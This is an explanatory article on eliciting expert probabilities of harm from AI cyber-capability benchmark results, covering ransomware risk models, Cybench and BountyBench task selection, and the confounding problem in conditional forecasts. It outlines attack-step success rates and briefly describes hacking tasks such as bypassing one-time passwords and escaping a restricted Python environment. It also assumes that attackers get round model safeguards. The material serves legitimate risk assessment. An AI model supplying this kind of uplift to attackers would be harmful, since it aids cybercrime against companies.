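# Eliciting harm probabilities conditional on AI capability evaluation results

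## Why evaluation scores must be translated into probabilities of harm

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, and when they are concerned about misuse, they test abilities such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines as a standardised set of tasks for measuring abilities across a range of AI systems. Cybench, for example, has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and a model's score is the share it solves.

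Eliciting a harm probability from an evaluation result means asking experts how likely a certain harm would be if an AI model could do that well on the test. This is necessary because a score describes an AI model's performance in a test environment, where nobody loses any money. For harm to follow, someone must want to attack and must get access to the AI model without its safeguards. The attack also requires a victim with a weakness, and the victim's defences must fail. Murray and colleagues therefore treat capability as only the source of risk. A weaker AI model available to thousands of people could add more to the yearly cost of cybercrime than a very capable one that never leaves the laboratory, which may add nothing.

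### Capability thresholds

In their published safety frameworks, the leading developers set capability thresholds, run evaluations to see whether an AI model has crossed one, and apply stronger safeguards if it has. They do not usually translate the results into probabilities of harm. OpenAI, for instance, has defined one threshold by whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Capability thresholds are attractive because developers can test a model's capabilities before release, but can observe the harm it does only afterwards.

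Capability thresholds leave the size of the risk unknown on both sides of the line. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer who never measures risk cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces it, or whether the reduction is enough. They also object that thresholds treat each ability in isolation, when two abilities that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, and that thresholds leave out how attackers behave and whom they choose to attack. By contrast, the US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An engineer can argue about whether a given part meets that figure, which isn't possible with a threshold worded in terms of "meaningful help".

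European rules have started to push developers further, towards estimating the probability of harm. The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The rules behind the Code took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission scheduled enforcement to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers who sign the safety chapter commit to processes for keeping systemic risks acceptable. These include risk modelling, which means, in the Code's words as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialize". Signatories must then estimate both the probability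 and the severity of the harm, so they need a way to translate their test results into probabilities.

### The risk equation

In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues, a team of twenty with eight members at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, built nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks around one multiplication:

annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

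Each quantity on the right is a node of the risk model, and a node can contain smaller nodes. For example, the probability of success breaks down into the probabilities of getting through each step of the attack.

One of the nine cases concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, entering through a flaw in software that the company exposes to the internet. They also steal data so that they can threaten to publish it. The table gives the values that Murray and colleagues chose, assuming the groups have no useful help from AI. They put a 5 per cent chance on the value being below the low figure and a 5 per cent chance on it being above the high one.

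| Node | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3m | $0.65m | $1.5m |

Few of these figures are strictly measurements. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started with an assumed 700 or so affiliates, the crews that rent ransomware from its makers, and supposed that about 200 of these were skilled groups of ten. They then multiplied by the share that attack companies of this size (40 per cent), the share that both steal and lock data (40 per cent) and the share of break-ins that use a software flaw (29 per cent), which leaves about ten groups. Their three rough estimates of attempts per year were 150, based on the working hours of a ten-person team, 350, based on the number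 of successes per criminal in past cases, and 400, based on the income a group would need to stay together. They settled on 200, relying mainly on the first estimate.

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, including gaining entry (60 per cent), running malicious code (50 per cent), obtaining administrator rights (70 per cent) and spreading through the network (65 per cent). The product is only 6.4 per cent, even though no single step looks hopeless for the attacker. About 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom, and the mean payment is $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000. Adding the recovery cost brings the total damage to roughly $0.8 million.

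Multiplying 10 × 200 × 0.064 gives 128 successful attacks a year, which at $0.8 million each cause about $102 million of damage. This is the baseline, the value when attackers have no useful help from AI, and each node also has its own baseline. Murray and colleagues checked the result against what the criminals would earn, about $210,000 each before costs, and found it plausible. The check is loose, and some of the inputs depend on others. For instance, the figure of 350 attempts is based on a success rate of about one in ten. With the risk model's rate of 6.4 per cent, the same reasoning would give roughly 550.

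Uplift is the change from the baseline caused by access to an AI model. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI model makes the groups better at running malicious code on a victim's machines, raising the chance of success at this one step from 50 to 75 per cent. The overall chance of success then rises from 6.4 to 9.6 per cent, and annual harm from $102 million to about $154 million. If the AI model also draws in five more groups, annual harm reaches $230 million. Because the values at the nodes are multiplied together, moderate help in two places can more than double the total harm, and a threshold on any single ability would not detect this.

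All of these probabilities are conditional. A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the chance of A given that B is true. In the ransomware case, the 65 per cent for spreading through the network applies only to attackers who have already completed the preceding step, so the probabilities of the steps can be multiplied without counting the same failure twice. When attackers use AI, the probability also depends on what the AI model can do. An expert might put the chance of entry at 75 per cent, given an AI model that solves a certain hard task, without estimating whether such a model exists. Murray and colleagues assume throughout that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities, so the expert is not predicting whether criminals will obtain it either. To account for effective safeguards, they would multiply by the probability that an attacker gets that access.

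### Why experts, and how they answer

The best evidence about a node would come from an uplift study, which compares people who attempt a task with an AI model's help to a control group who attempt it without. Such studies are expensive, and each result applies only to the AI model tested, which a newer one soon replaces. Some nodes cannot be studied this way. For example, nobody can stage a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack real espionage targets.

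Incident records do not fill the gap either. Attackers publish little, and mostly about attacks that worked, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. Murray and colleagues judged in their methodology paper that reports of incidents involving AI were too scarce in 2025 for reliable statistics. More data would help with current AI models, but a developer planning its next release has to judge a model that has not been built yet, which no record of past crime can cover.

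Benchmarks are cheap to run, and one can describe a score that no AI model has reached. But they have no verified link to the nodes of a risk model. Murray and colleagues rely on expert judgement for that link, just as the nuclear industry uses expert judgement where it lacks data. Forecasters of biological risk have likewise estimated the chance of an epidemic given hypothetical test results.

Simply asking a few specialists for a number is a poor way to estimate the probability of harm. People anchor on irrelevant figures, give too much weight to events they easily recall, and tend to be overconfident. Structured protocols for expert elicitation are designed to reduce these biases. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and then answer again.

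*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes the protocol's steps. Each expert first studies the question and gives a private estimate. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ, what evidence they relied on and whether they read the question in the same way. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate. The experts don't have to agree, because the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them. Consensus was also not required in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, where participants used the protocol to judge whether published social-science claims would replicate.

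For every quantity, an expert reports a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. Experts choose their own confidence level, even though the organisers will convert all the ranges to a common level, because earlier research found that people are less overconfident when they have to state the level themselves.

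Hemming and colleagues convert each range to a common confidence level of 80 per cent by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80 and dividing it by the stated confidence. An expert whose best guess is 50 per cent, with a range from 40 to 65 and a confidence of 60 per cent, ends up with a range from about 37 to 70. The experts see the converted range before the second round and can change it if it does not match what they believe.

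There is some evidence that the procedure works. Hemming and colleagues had 76 people estimate 14 future quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish, and scored the answers when the measurements came in. The pooled estimates almost always did better than individual ones, and discussion improved them further. Part of the benefit came from catching simple mistakes. One participant had put the starfish density at 60 per survey tow and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. In a group of ten, that mistake would have added about 6 to the average.

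How far this applies to AI is less clear. The reef participants were forecasting things that monitoring programmes already measured, and the last outcomes were known within about seven months. Forecasts for most of the AI questions will never be checked against outcomes, because nobody will observe ransomware groups equipped with an AI model that can solve benchmark tasks only up to a chosen difficulty. Hemming and colleagues distinguish knowing a subject from being able to apply that knowledge to new circumstances, and they note that experts with the first ability may lack the second. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for their cyber study and recruited nine. The study called for both abilities, along with some understanding of AI.

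It remains unclear whether experts can translate scores into harm well, since they must reason from a test to a crime they have not seen committed in that way. It is also unclear whether such a translation lasts. Murray and colleagues want a fixed mapping, so that one can look up a new AI model's score and read off the risk. That requires that the benchmark can still distinguish between AI models and that crime and defence stay roughly as the experts pictured them. The second condition is already demanding. According to survey figures cited in the cyber report by Murray and colleagues, the average ransom payment across companies of all sizes fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025.

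## Choosing an indicator for each part of the risk model

Murray and colleagues connect an AI model's abilities to the risk model by attaching an indicator to each node. An indicator is a measurement of the AI model that gives indirect evidence about the node's value, and in practice it is a benchmark result. The choice of indicator matters because the experts will give all their later estimates in terms of it. If the benchmark has little to do with the node, the experts have to guess at the connection, and careful questioning or averaging their estimates will not fix that.

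### The selection criteria

Murray and colleagues set five conditions for benchmarks in their cyber report, including the three described here. The best AI models had to score well below the maximum, since a benchmark they all pass cannot be used to distinguish them. Researchers had to accept the benchmark as a sound measure, which the team judged from signs such as citations and leaderboard placements. The tasks had to resemble what attackers do at the relevant node of the risk model.

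The other two conditions concerned scoring and difficulty. Scoring could not depend on another AI model, because a change to the scorer would make old results incomparable with new ones. The tasks also had to be rankable by difficulty, so that one task could represent a level of ability. Forty tasks allow about a trillion combinations of passes and failures. If an AI model that solves one task can be assumed to solve all the easier ones, only 41 levels remain, and an expert can be asked about a handful of them.

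Murray and colleagues screened 24 cyber benchmarks. They excluded most of them for consisting of multiple-choice questions, which are unlike a real attack, or for using an AI model as the judge. Only Cybench and BountyBench remained.

### Cybench and BountyBench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) uses professional-level tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a secret string called the flag. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. In one task, the AI model gets the files of a website protected by one-time passwords. The login details are in the code, and an error in how the site compares values lets an intruder skip the one-time password. A simple program can score the attempt by checking for the flag.

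Each task has a First Solve Time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it during the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. When Zhang and colleagues tested eight AI models in 2024, none solved a task with a First Solve Time above 11 minutes without hints, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded. First Solve Time was therefore a good guide to difficulty for that year's models. It is still a noisy measure, because a tedious task can take a long time without being hard, and the fastest team may differ greatly from the average one.

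*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses flaws in real software. It includes 25 rebuilt systems containing 40 vulnerabilities that outsiders had reported through bug bounty programs, in which organisations pay for such reports. The rewards ranged from $10 to $30,485 per vulnerability. One of the systems was Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where any user could delete another user's project because the code didn't check who had made the request.

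Each flaw has three tasks: finding it (Detect), attacking it given a description (Exploit) and repairing it (Patch). Murray and colleagues use Detect, which they consider the hardest and the most relevant to their risk models. The AI model receives the code and must write a working attack without being told where the weakness is. A program then runs the attack against the vulnerable version and against repaired versions. If the attack works on the vulnerable version but fails on a repaired one, the AI model has found the flaw that was repaired in that version. Attacks that visibly damage the system, for example by making the server unavailable, also count. But an AI model that found a real flaw unknown to the benchmark's makers would get no credit unless its attack did such damage.

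Detect left the most room for improvement in the 2025 tests, with a best score of 12.5 per cent, compared with 67.5 per cent on Exploit and 90 per cent on Patch.

### Ranking tasks by difficulty

BountyBench has no equivalent of First Solve Time. Murray and colleagues found that the size of the bounty, an obvious substitute, did not always match the difficulty of the task. Success rates across many AI models would measure difficulty more directly, but there are few results to calculate them from. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page covers ten AI models and 24 tasks, with only 28 per cent of the combinations tested, or fewer than three results per task on average.

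Murray and colleagues instead had an AI model rank the tasks from their descriptions in four ways. The model scored each task's difficulty and estimated how long a human would need to complete it. It also repeatedly picked the easiest remaining task, then did the same starting from the hardest. The researchers combined the four rankings by Borda count, a voting method that turns positions into points. In the version below, a task earns one point for every task ranked easier than it. The three tasks and their rankings are invented.

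| Ranking method | Order, easiest to hardest | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty score | A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Estimated human time | A, C, B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Picking the easiest | B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Picking the hardest | A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | A, B, C | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The final order is A, B, C, although two of the four rankings differ from it. The totals don't measure amounts of difficulty, so C is not necessarily seven times as hard as A, even though it has seven times as many points.

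Averaging removes errors that differ between the rankings, but not errors that they share. If the AI model misjudges a whole class of flaws, all four rankings are likely to be wrong in the same direction. For this reason Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to rank some of the tasks independently and compared the two orders. In their methodology paper, they report high agreement between experts and the automated ranking. This agreement is evidence that the order reflects what humans find hard. Different tasks may be hard for AI models, which do not always solve tasks in the ranked order.

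BountyBench also offers a way to vary difficulty without ranking different flaws against one another. Zhang and colleagues gave AI models increasing amounts of information about a flaw, starting with none and then naming the general type of weakness, and found that performance rose with the amount of information. These levels have a natural order because a hint should not normally make a task harder.

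### Matching benchmarks to nodes

For each node, Murray and colleagues choose the benchmark with the most tasks relevant to it. In the ransomware case, ten nodes need a benchmark. Four of the nine attack steps do not need one because they already succeed at least 85 per cent of the time, so AI can add little.

Murray and colleagues use BountyBench as the indicator for gaining entry, running malicious code and obtaining administrator rights. It suits these steps because its tasks involve attacking software exposed to the internet and working in a realistic environment. They also use it for the number of groups and the number of attempts, reasoning that more criminals will try, and try more often, if the early steps become easier. This adds an assumption about criminals' motives that no hacking task can test.

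Cybench is the indicator for the other five nodes, though it often fits them poorly. Its cryptography tasks are relevant to the step where attackers lock the victim's files, and to the cost of recovering them. Murray and colleagues concede that neither benchmark is ideal for the step of spreading through a network, and they chose Cybench because a few of its tasks involve more than one server. They also use it for the chance that the victim pays, arguing that better encryption may give the attacker more leverage in negotiations. They think the size of the ransom probably has little correlation with either benchmark.

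None of the benchmarks that passed the screening covered social engineering, or tricking people into giving access or money. The screening criteria may be part of the reason. A program can check a flag, but it can't easily check whether an email would fool an accountant, so a test of persuasion usually needs a human or an AI judge.

This gap affects the results. For most of their scenarios, Murray and colleagues used AI models in place of experts. With the AI of 2025, these simulated experts estimated the largest relative increase in harm for the phishing scenario. They cited existing AI models' ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets, which neither benchmark measures. The estimates seem to have rested on general knowledge about AI models, and the hacking score seems to have done little more than indicate how advanced the AI model was.

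According to Murray and colleagues, uplift estimates that stay low from the easiest task to the hardest would be one sign of a badly chosen benchmark. Their human experts' estimates rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks than across the Cybench tasks. BountyBench may be more relevant to its nodes, or the five tasks shown to the experts may have covered a wider range of difficulty, but the study's data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

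### What conditioning on the benchmark captures

Once a step has a benchmark, the expert estimates

P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

where sᵢ means that step i succeeds, sᵢ₋₁ that the step before it succeeded, and B is the AI model's level on the benchmark, or the baseline. When every step uses the same benchmark, the chance of a successful attack is

P(attack succeeds | B) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

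Conditioning on the preceding step alone is enough if attackers can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones. But real attackers may repeat steps or change their order. The formula also treats each step as either a success or a failure, so a break-in that leaves traces counts as a success even though the traces may make later steps harder.

Including B at every step accounts for the way a strong AI model helps with many steps at once. Suppose an attack has two steps, and attackers are equally likely to have a weak AI model, with which each step succeeds 30 per cent of the time, or a strong one, with which each succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The whole attack succeeds 9 per cent of the time with the weak model and 81 per cent with the strong one, so the average is 45 per cent. Averaging each step first gives 60 per cent, and multiplying those averages gives 36 per cent, which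 is too low. The correct method is to multiply the step probabilities with B held fixed and then average the results.

The alternative would be to estimate how each pair of nodes varies together. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of nodes. Five nodes have ten pairs, and ten nodes have 45. They add that most current risk models assume that nodes are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

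### Using several benchmarks for one node

Many nodes would ideally have more than one benchmark. For example, the chance of spreading through a network might depend both on finding flaws and on planning a long operation. But each added benchmark multiplies the number of estimates. If each benchmark has five levels, an expert makes five estimates per node with one benchmark, 25 with two and 125 with three. The expert must consider every combination of levels, including an AI model that is strong on one benchmark and weak on another. In the ransomware case, each expert's 50 estimates would become 250 with two benchmarks per node, and Murray and colleagues report that the existing process already takes weeks or months.

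One proposal is to ask only about the combinations most likely to matter. The other, not yet carried out, is to use a hidden capability factor, a quantity that nobody measures directly but that is assumed to affect scores on several benchmarks, much as general mathematical ability affects marks in algebra and geometry. In a simple version, each benchmark score equals a constant, plus the hidden ability multiplied by a weight for that benchmark, plus an error. Researchers would estimate the weights from the scores of many AI models. Experts would then give estimates at five levels of the hidden ability, so each node would again need only five estimates.

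The factor would also link nodes that use different benchmarks. At present, an AI model's Cybench and BountyBench levels enter the ransomware calculation separately. This isn't a problem when both levels are known, but if they are uncertain and vary independently, the calculation leaves out the fact that an AI model that is good at one benchmark tends to be good at the other.

A single hidden-ability factor is hard to use as an indicator because nobody has seen an AI model with "a hidden ability of 2". The experts would need examples of what such a model can do, and choosing those examples brings back the problem of picking representative tasks. Using a single factor also means assuming that abilities rise together, which is doubtful for skills as different as cryptography and persuasion.

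### Alternatives to benchmarks

Benchmarks serve as the indicators mainly because they cost less and stay usable for longer. Other kinds of evidence are often more relevant to real attacks. They include red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of an AI model, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

| Indicator | Relevance to real attacks | Cost | Shelf life |
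|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Indirect | Low | Until AI models reach the top |
| Cyber range | Closer, with more open-ended tasks | High to build, then reusable | Until AI models master it |
| Red-teaming | High for the behaviour under test | High | Short, as it concerns one AI model |
| Uplift study | High, as it measures help given to people | High | Short, as it concerns one AI model |
| Incident reports | Real harm, but patchy records | Low where reports exist | Short, as they describe past AI models |

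The workshop participants had a low opinion of benchmarks as inputs to risk models. Jackson, Murray and colleagues regard benchmarks as most useful for showing that an ability exists, and say they provide little information about how likely it is to be used or how much harm would follow. The participants broadly agreed that benchmarks should be tailored to particular risk scenarios. They welcomed the move towards open-ended tests such as the cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute. A range with several connected machines could test the ability to spread through a network much more directly than Cybench does.

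Incident reports may not show what AI contributed to an attack, even when the attack is well documented, and the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record it. The baseline without AI is also becoming harder to observe as criminals build AI into their ordinary work. Jackson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies may eventually be the only way to estimate uplift.

Cybersecurity has relatively plentiful data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can draw on decades of breach reports and vulnerability records, whereas biosecurity has no comparable database of attacks. A panel on biological weapons must therefore rely more on reasoning about attacks that have never happened.

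## What exactly the expert is asked to suppose

SaferAI first tried turning benchmark results into probabilities at a two-hour online workshop, which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The participants considered a criminal group that had used a targeted email to get into a large American company's systems and now had to create and install malware. For each of five Cybench tasks in turn, they estimated the group's chance of success with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, supposing that the task was "the hardest task that the LLM can solve".

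The participants soon wanted to know what level of defence to assume, how good the average criminal group is at using AI, and how long the group has. They also asked whether the AI model can solve the task once or consistently, and whether it needs several attempts. Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were answering under slightly different assumptions, and discarded the answers of two of the seven who had completed the exercise after later conversations confirmed that both had misread the question.

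### Terms the question has to settle

Murray and colleagues tightened the wording in their later methodology paper and cyber report. The table compares the two versions. The date and the averaging in the right-hand column come from the instructions they gave to AI models standing in for experts.

| Term | First workshop | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | No rate given | More than nine times in ten |
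| Attempts at the task | Not stated | One |
| Access | Full, with safeguards bypassed | The same |
| Attacker's skill | Not stated, but any use of the AI model allowed | A described group, averaged over differences in skill |
| Time allowed | Not stated | No general limit |
| Defence | A large company, at no stated level | A described target, averaged over differences in defences |
| Date | Not stated | June 2025 |

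Reliability means little without the number of attempts. If an AI model solves a task in 30 per cent of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. One expert could reasonably say that this model can solve the task, and another that it can't. A failed attempt matters little in a hacking competition, but it may set off an alarm in a company's network, as experts in the later ransomware study by Murray and colleagues pointed out.

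Both versions assume full access, which Murray and colleagues justify in the cyber report by noting that attackers could still get round the safeguards of even the most advanced AI models. If the calculation includes the chance of getting access, that chance should apply only to the uplift. Suppose a group succeeds 25 per cent of the time without AI and 40 per cent with it, and has an even chance of getting access. Its overall chance of success is 32.5 per cent, which is 25 plus half of the 15-point uplift, because a group without access can still attack in the old way. Halving the 40 per cent instead would give 20 per cent, which is lower than the group's chance without AI.

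Supposing that attackers can use the AI model in any way they like leaves open how well they use it. Some workshop participants gave low estimates partly because they thought few criminals could build effective tools around an AI model. In the ransomware study, some experts expected AI to raise the average success rate by helping the weaker groups. Others replied that any established group already has the skills it needs. Weaker groups may also carry out fewer attacks, so the average depends on whether the expert averages over groups or over attempts. The expert should average over attempts, because the risk equation multiplies the success rate by the number of attempts.

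The time allowed for each attempt also has to fit the rest of the risk model. In the ransomware case, a group of ten makes about 200 attempts a year, which leaves roughly 18 days of one person's time per attempt. If an expert imagines the whole group working on one victim for months, their estimated success rate won't apply to the attempts in the model.

Defences can matter more than the AI model. When the ransomware experts discussed obtaining administrator rights, some argued that success depends mainly on how the victim has set up its security. Two experts who agree about the AI model could therefore give very different numbers if they assume different defences. The assumed date also matters because defences change. Murray and colleagues told their AI stand-ins to assume that it was June 2025, while warning them that some of the hypothetical AI models were not yet plausible. For those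 models, the estimates describe a future AI model attacking the companies of 2025, which may never happen.

### The AI model each expert imagines

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues encourage experts to infer what else an AI model could do if it could solve the task, rather than focus on the particular skills the task requires, because criminals don't break into companies by solving competition puzzles. They also specify that the model can solve the easier tasks and will usually fail on harder ones.

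The workshop shows why experts need to know whether the AI model can also solve easier tasks. One participant gave the criminals a 45 per cent chance with an AI model for which the hardest solvable task was Network Tools, which took the fastest human team 42 minutes. For Unbreakable, which took just over two hours, the same participant gave 40 per cent, explaining that the previous AI model would be more useful for making malware. But under the later definition, an AI model that can solve Unbreakable can also solve Network Tools, so it should be at least as useful. The participant seems to have thought the task described what the AI model was good at, while the organisers meant it as an upper limit on what the model could do.

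Even when experts give similar numbers, they may be picturing different AI models. The Network Tools task involves attacking a program written in Rust. One participant inferred that the model could help find unknown flaws in software. Another took the task as a sign of skill in Rust, which would be useful for writing malware. A third compared the model with tools that criminals already have or can buy. All three gave final estimates between 41 and 45 per cent. If a new model turned out to be good at Rust but poor at finding unknown flaws, only one of the three estimates would clearly apply to it.

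Murray and colleagues have their AI stand-ins describe the hypothetical AI model before giving a number, including which problems the model could probably solve, the simplest ones it could not, and the abilities on which the task gives little information. The stand-ins are also supposed to assume that abilities generally rise together, with less certainty for skills that are far from the task. A panel of human experts could work from one such description. The experts would then imagine roughly the same model, but whoever wrote the description would already have made much of the judgement that the panel was there to make.

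### Learning a score and supposing an AI model

Even when all these terms are defined, the word "if" is still ambiguous. An expert might imagine learning that an AI model has reached the score, and consider what else is probably true of a world where that has happened. Or the expert might imagine that somebody makes such a model available today, with everything else unchanged.

The two readings can give different answers. Suppose that, once criminals have a high-scoring AI model, the probability of harm is 4 per cent if defences are strong and 8 per cent if they are weak. Suppose also that strong and weak defences are equally likely overall, but that P(strong | high score) = 0.8, perhaps because the same progress in AI that raises scores also gives defenders better tools.

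On the first reading, the score is evidence about the defences:

P(harm | high score) = 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 8% = 4.8%

On the second reading, the even split remains:

P(harm | do(high score)) = 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 8% = 6%

The first reading is called evidential and the second causal. The "do" marks a deliberate change and comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Jackson and colleagues describe his do-calculus as a mathematical framework for predicting the effects of interventions.

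A forecast needs the evidential reading. An insurer that wants to predict losses in a year when high-scoring AI models exist should allow for everything that tends to come with them, including better defences. A decision about deployment needs the causal reading, because the developer wants to know what releasing the AI model would change. The developer should not count strong defences as a benefit of the release if they have some other cause.

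The developer should still use what it knows about defences on the day of release. If it has good reason to think they are 80 per cent likely to be strong, the causal reading also gives 4.8 per cent. It must then compare that figure with the harm it would expect if it did not release the model and defences were equally likely to be strong.

Supposing that "everything else stays as it is" still allows people to react to the release. If the release would lead companies to repair their software faster, the causal estimate should include that effect. Murray and colleagues leave such reactions out of their cyber risk models, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Their estimates are therefore better suited to the first months after a release than to later years.

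### How conditional forecasts mix cause with correlation

Economists have met the same problem in conditional prediction markets, where traders bet on what will happen if some other event occurs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, give an example from the 2004 American presidential election. In January, market prices implied that the Democrats would win 55 per cent of the two-party vote if they nominated John Edwards, and 50 per cent if they nominated John Kerry. Edwards had only about a 15 per cent chance of the nomination, and would probably have needed an excellent campaign or a shift in public opinion to win it. Either would also have helped him in the general election. The 55 per cent therefore applied to worlds in which Edwards had come from behind. He might have done worse if the party had picked him because of the market, so the prices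 were not enough to show that it should.

The error can be large. During the same campaign, share prices rose and fell with George W. Bush's chances of re-election, and a simple analysis implied that his victory would raise American shares by about 20 per cent. But good economic news could have raised both share prices and his chances. On election night, when most of the news was about the votes themselves, the movements in the two markets implied an effect of only 2.5 to 4 per cent.

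Epidemiologists call this problem confounding, which means that two things are correlated because a third affects both. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an invented example in which who rules North Korea affects both an American election and the chance of a nuclear attack. A market would then show a link between the election's winner and an attack even if the winner had no effect on the chance of one.

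Forecasts about AI have the same weakness. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, experts predicted the cybercrime losses that Americans would report to the FBI in 2031. The median forecast was $46 billion if AI progress was slow until 2030 and $70 billion, or 52 per cent more, if it was rapid. The institute says such comparisons only partially identify the risk that rapid progress adds. The experts were free to consider other ways a world with rapid progress might differ, such as having better defences or more money to steal.

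The estimates are hard to correct afterwards using crime records. Murray and colleagues note that AI abilities and measures of cybercrime are both changing quickly, which makes it hard to attribute a rise in attacks to AI models at a particular level of ability.

### Making the condition less ambiguous

The most direct remedy is to specify the background conditions in the question. In the example above, an organiser could ask about strong and weak defences separately. The answers would be 4 and 8 per cent on either reading, and a forecaster and a developer could each weight them by the appropriate probabilities of strong and weak defences. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends a similar approach for forecasts that affect what they predict, and gives the example of climate scientists predicting temperatures for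 several air pollution scenarios. An alarming estimate of cyber risk might likewise prompt companies to improve their security. Fewer companies would then have weak defences, but the estimate for weak defences would still hold.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this remedy to AI. Its 272 experts estimated harm over five years under two scenarios. In one, called "Pragmatic Mitigations", organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Each expert still has to decide what such efforts would achieve. More precise scenarios would leave experts less to assume, but every extra scenario requires more estimates. In the ransomware case, using two levels of defence would double each expert's estimates from 50 to 100.

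Stating the date removes another source of confusion. Without a date, one expert may suppose that a very capable AI model arrives in 2030 and picture the defences of that year, while another pictures today's.

Randomisation would separate cause from correlation more reliably. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) considers markets whose forecasts determine which action to take. If the organisers always choose the action with the best forecast, traders may gain by misreporting their beliefs. One solution is to choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being taken. With a dangerous AI model, this would mean sometimes releasing it by lottery. An uplift study can apply the same principle much more safely by randomly choosing which participants get the AI model's help.

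As an alternative, Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest betting on an outside event that affects the condition but has no other influence on the outcome. For Edwards, this might have been a scandal that damaged his only rival. For AI, the event would have to give criminals a stronger model without changing anyone's defences. The theft of a model's files might qualify, but only if defenders did not hear about it.

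An easier safeguard is to also ask each expert for the probability of harm without AI, under the same background assumptions. Giving experts a baseline is not always enough. In the ransomware study, one expert's estimate for a node was three times lower than the baseline, apparently made without considering it.

Suppose that in the earlier example the probability of harm without the AI model would be 3 per cent with strong defences and 6 per cent with weak ones. If the two are equally likely, the AI model raises the probability from 4.5 to 6 per cent, or by 1.5 percentage points. If strong defences are 80 per cent likely, it raises the probability from 3.6 to 4.8 per cent, or by 1.2 points. But subtracting the even-split baseline of 4.5 per cent from the evidential figure of 4.8 per cent would give an uplift of only 0.3 points.

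## Estimates at a few benchmark tasks and the curve between them

After settling the question's wording, organisers must decide which scores to ask about. Asking about every task in Cybench would mean 40 estimates for a single node. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues aim for about five tasks per node and fill in the values between them. Each task at which experts give an estimate is called an anchor (the term is unrelated to anchoring bias). The resulting function, a score-to-harm mapping, gives the node's value for any score, including those the experts weren't asked about.

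### The 2025 pilot

Murray and colleagues built such a mapping at SaferAI's first workshop, a pilot study published in March 2025. It covered one node, the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating and installing malware. The organisers gave participants a baseline of 25 per cent, which professional forecasters had estimated in a separate study.

They chose five Cybench tasks that involved attack more than defence, related to making malware, and covered a wide range of difficulty. In the easiest, It Has Begun, the solver reads a malicious script and finds the two halves of a flag hidden in it. Next comes Network Tools, the attack on a Rust program. In Unbreakable, the solver must make a Python program reveal a file, although the program rejects many of the characters and words normally needed. In Just Another Pickle Jail, the solver escapes a restricted environment for loading saved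 Python objects. In Frog WAF, the solver has to get past a web firewall and run commands on the server behind it.

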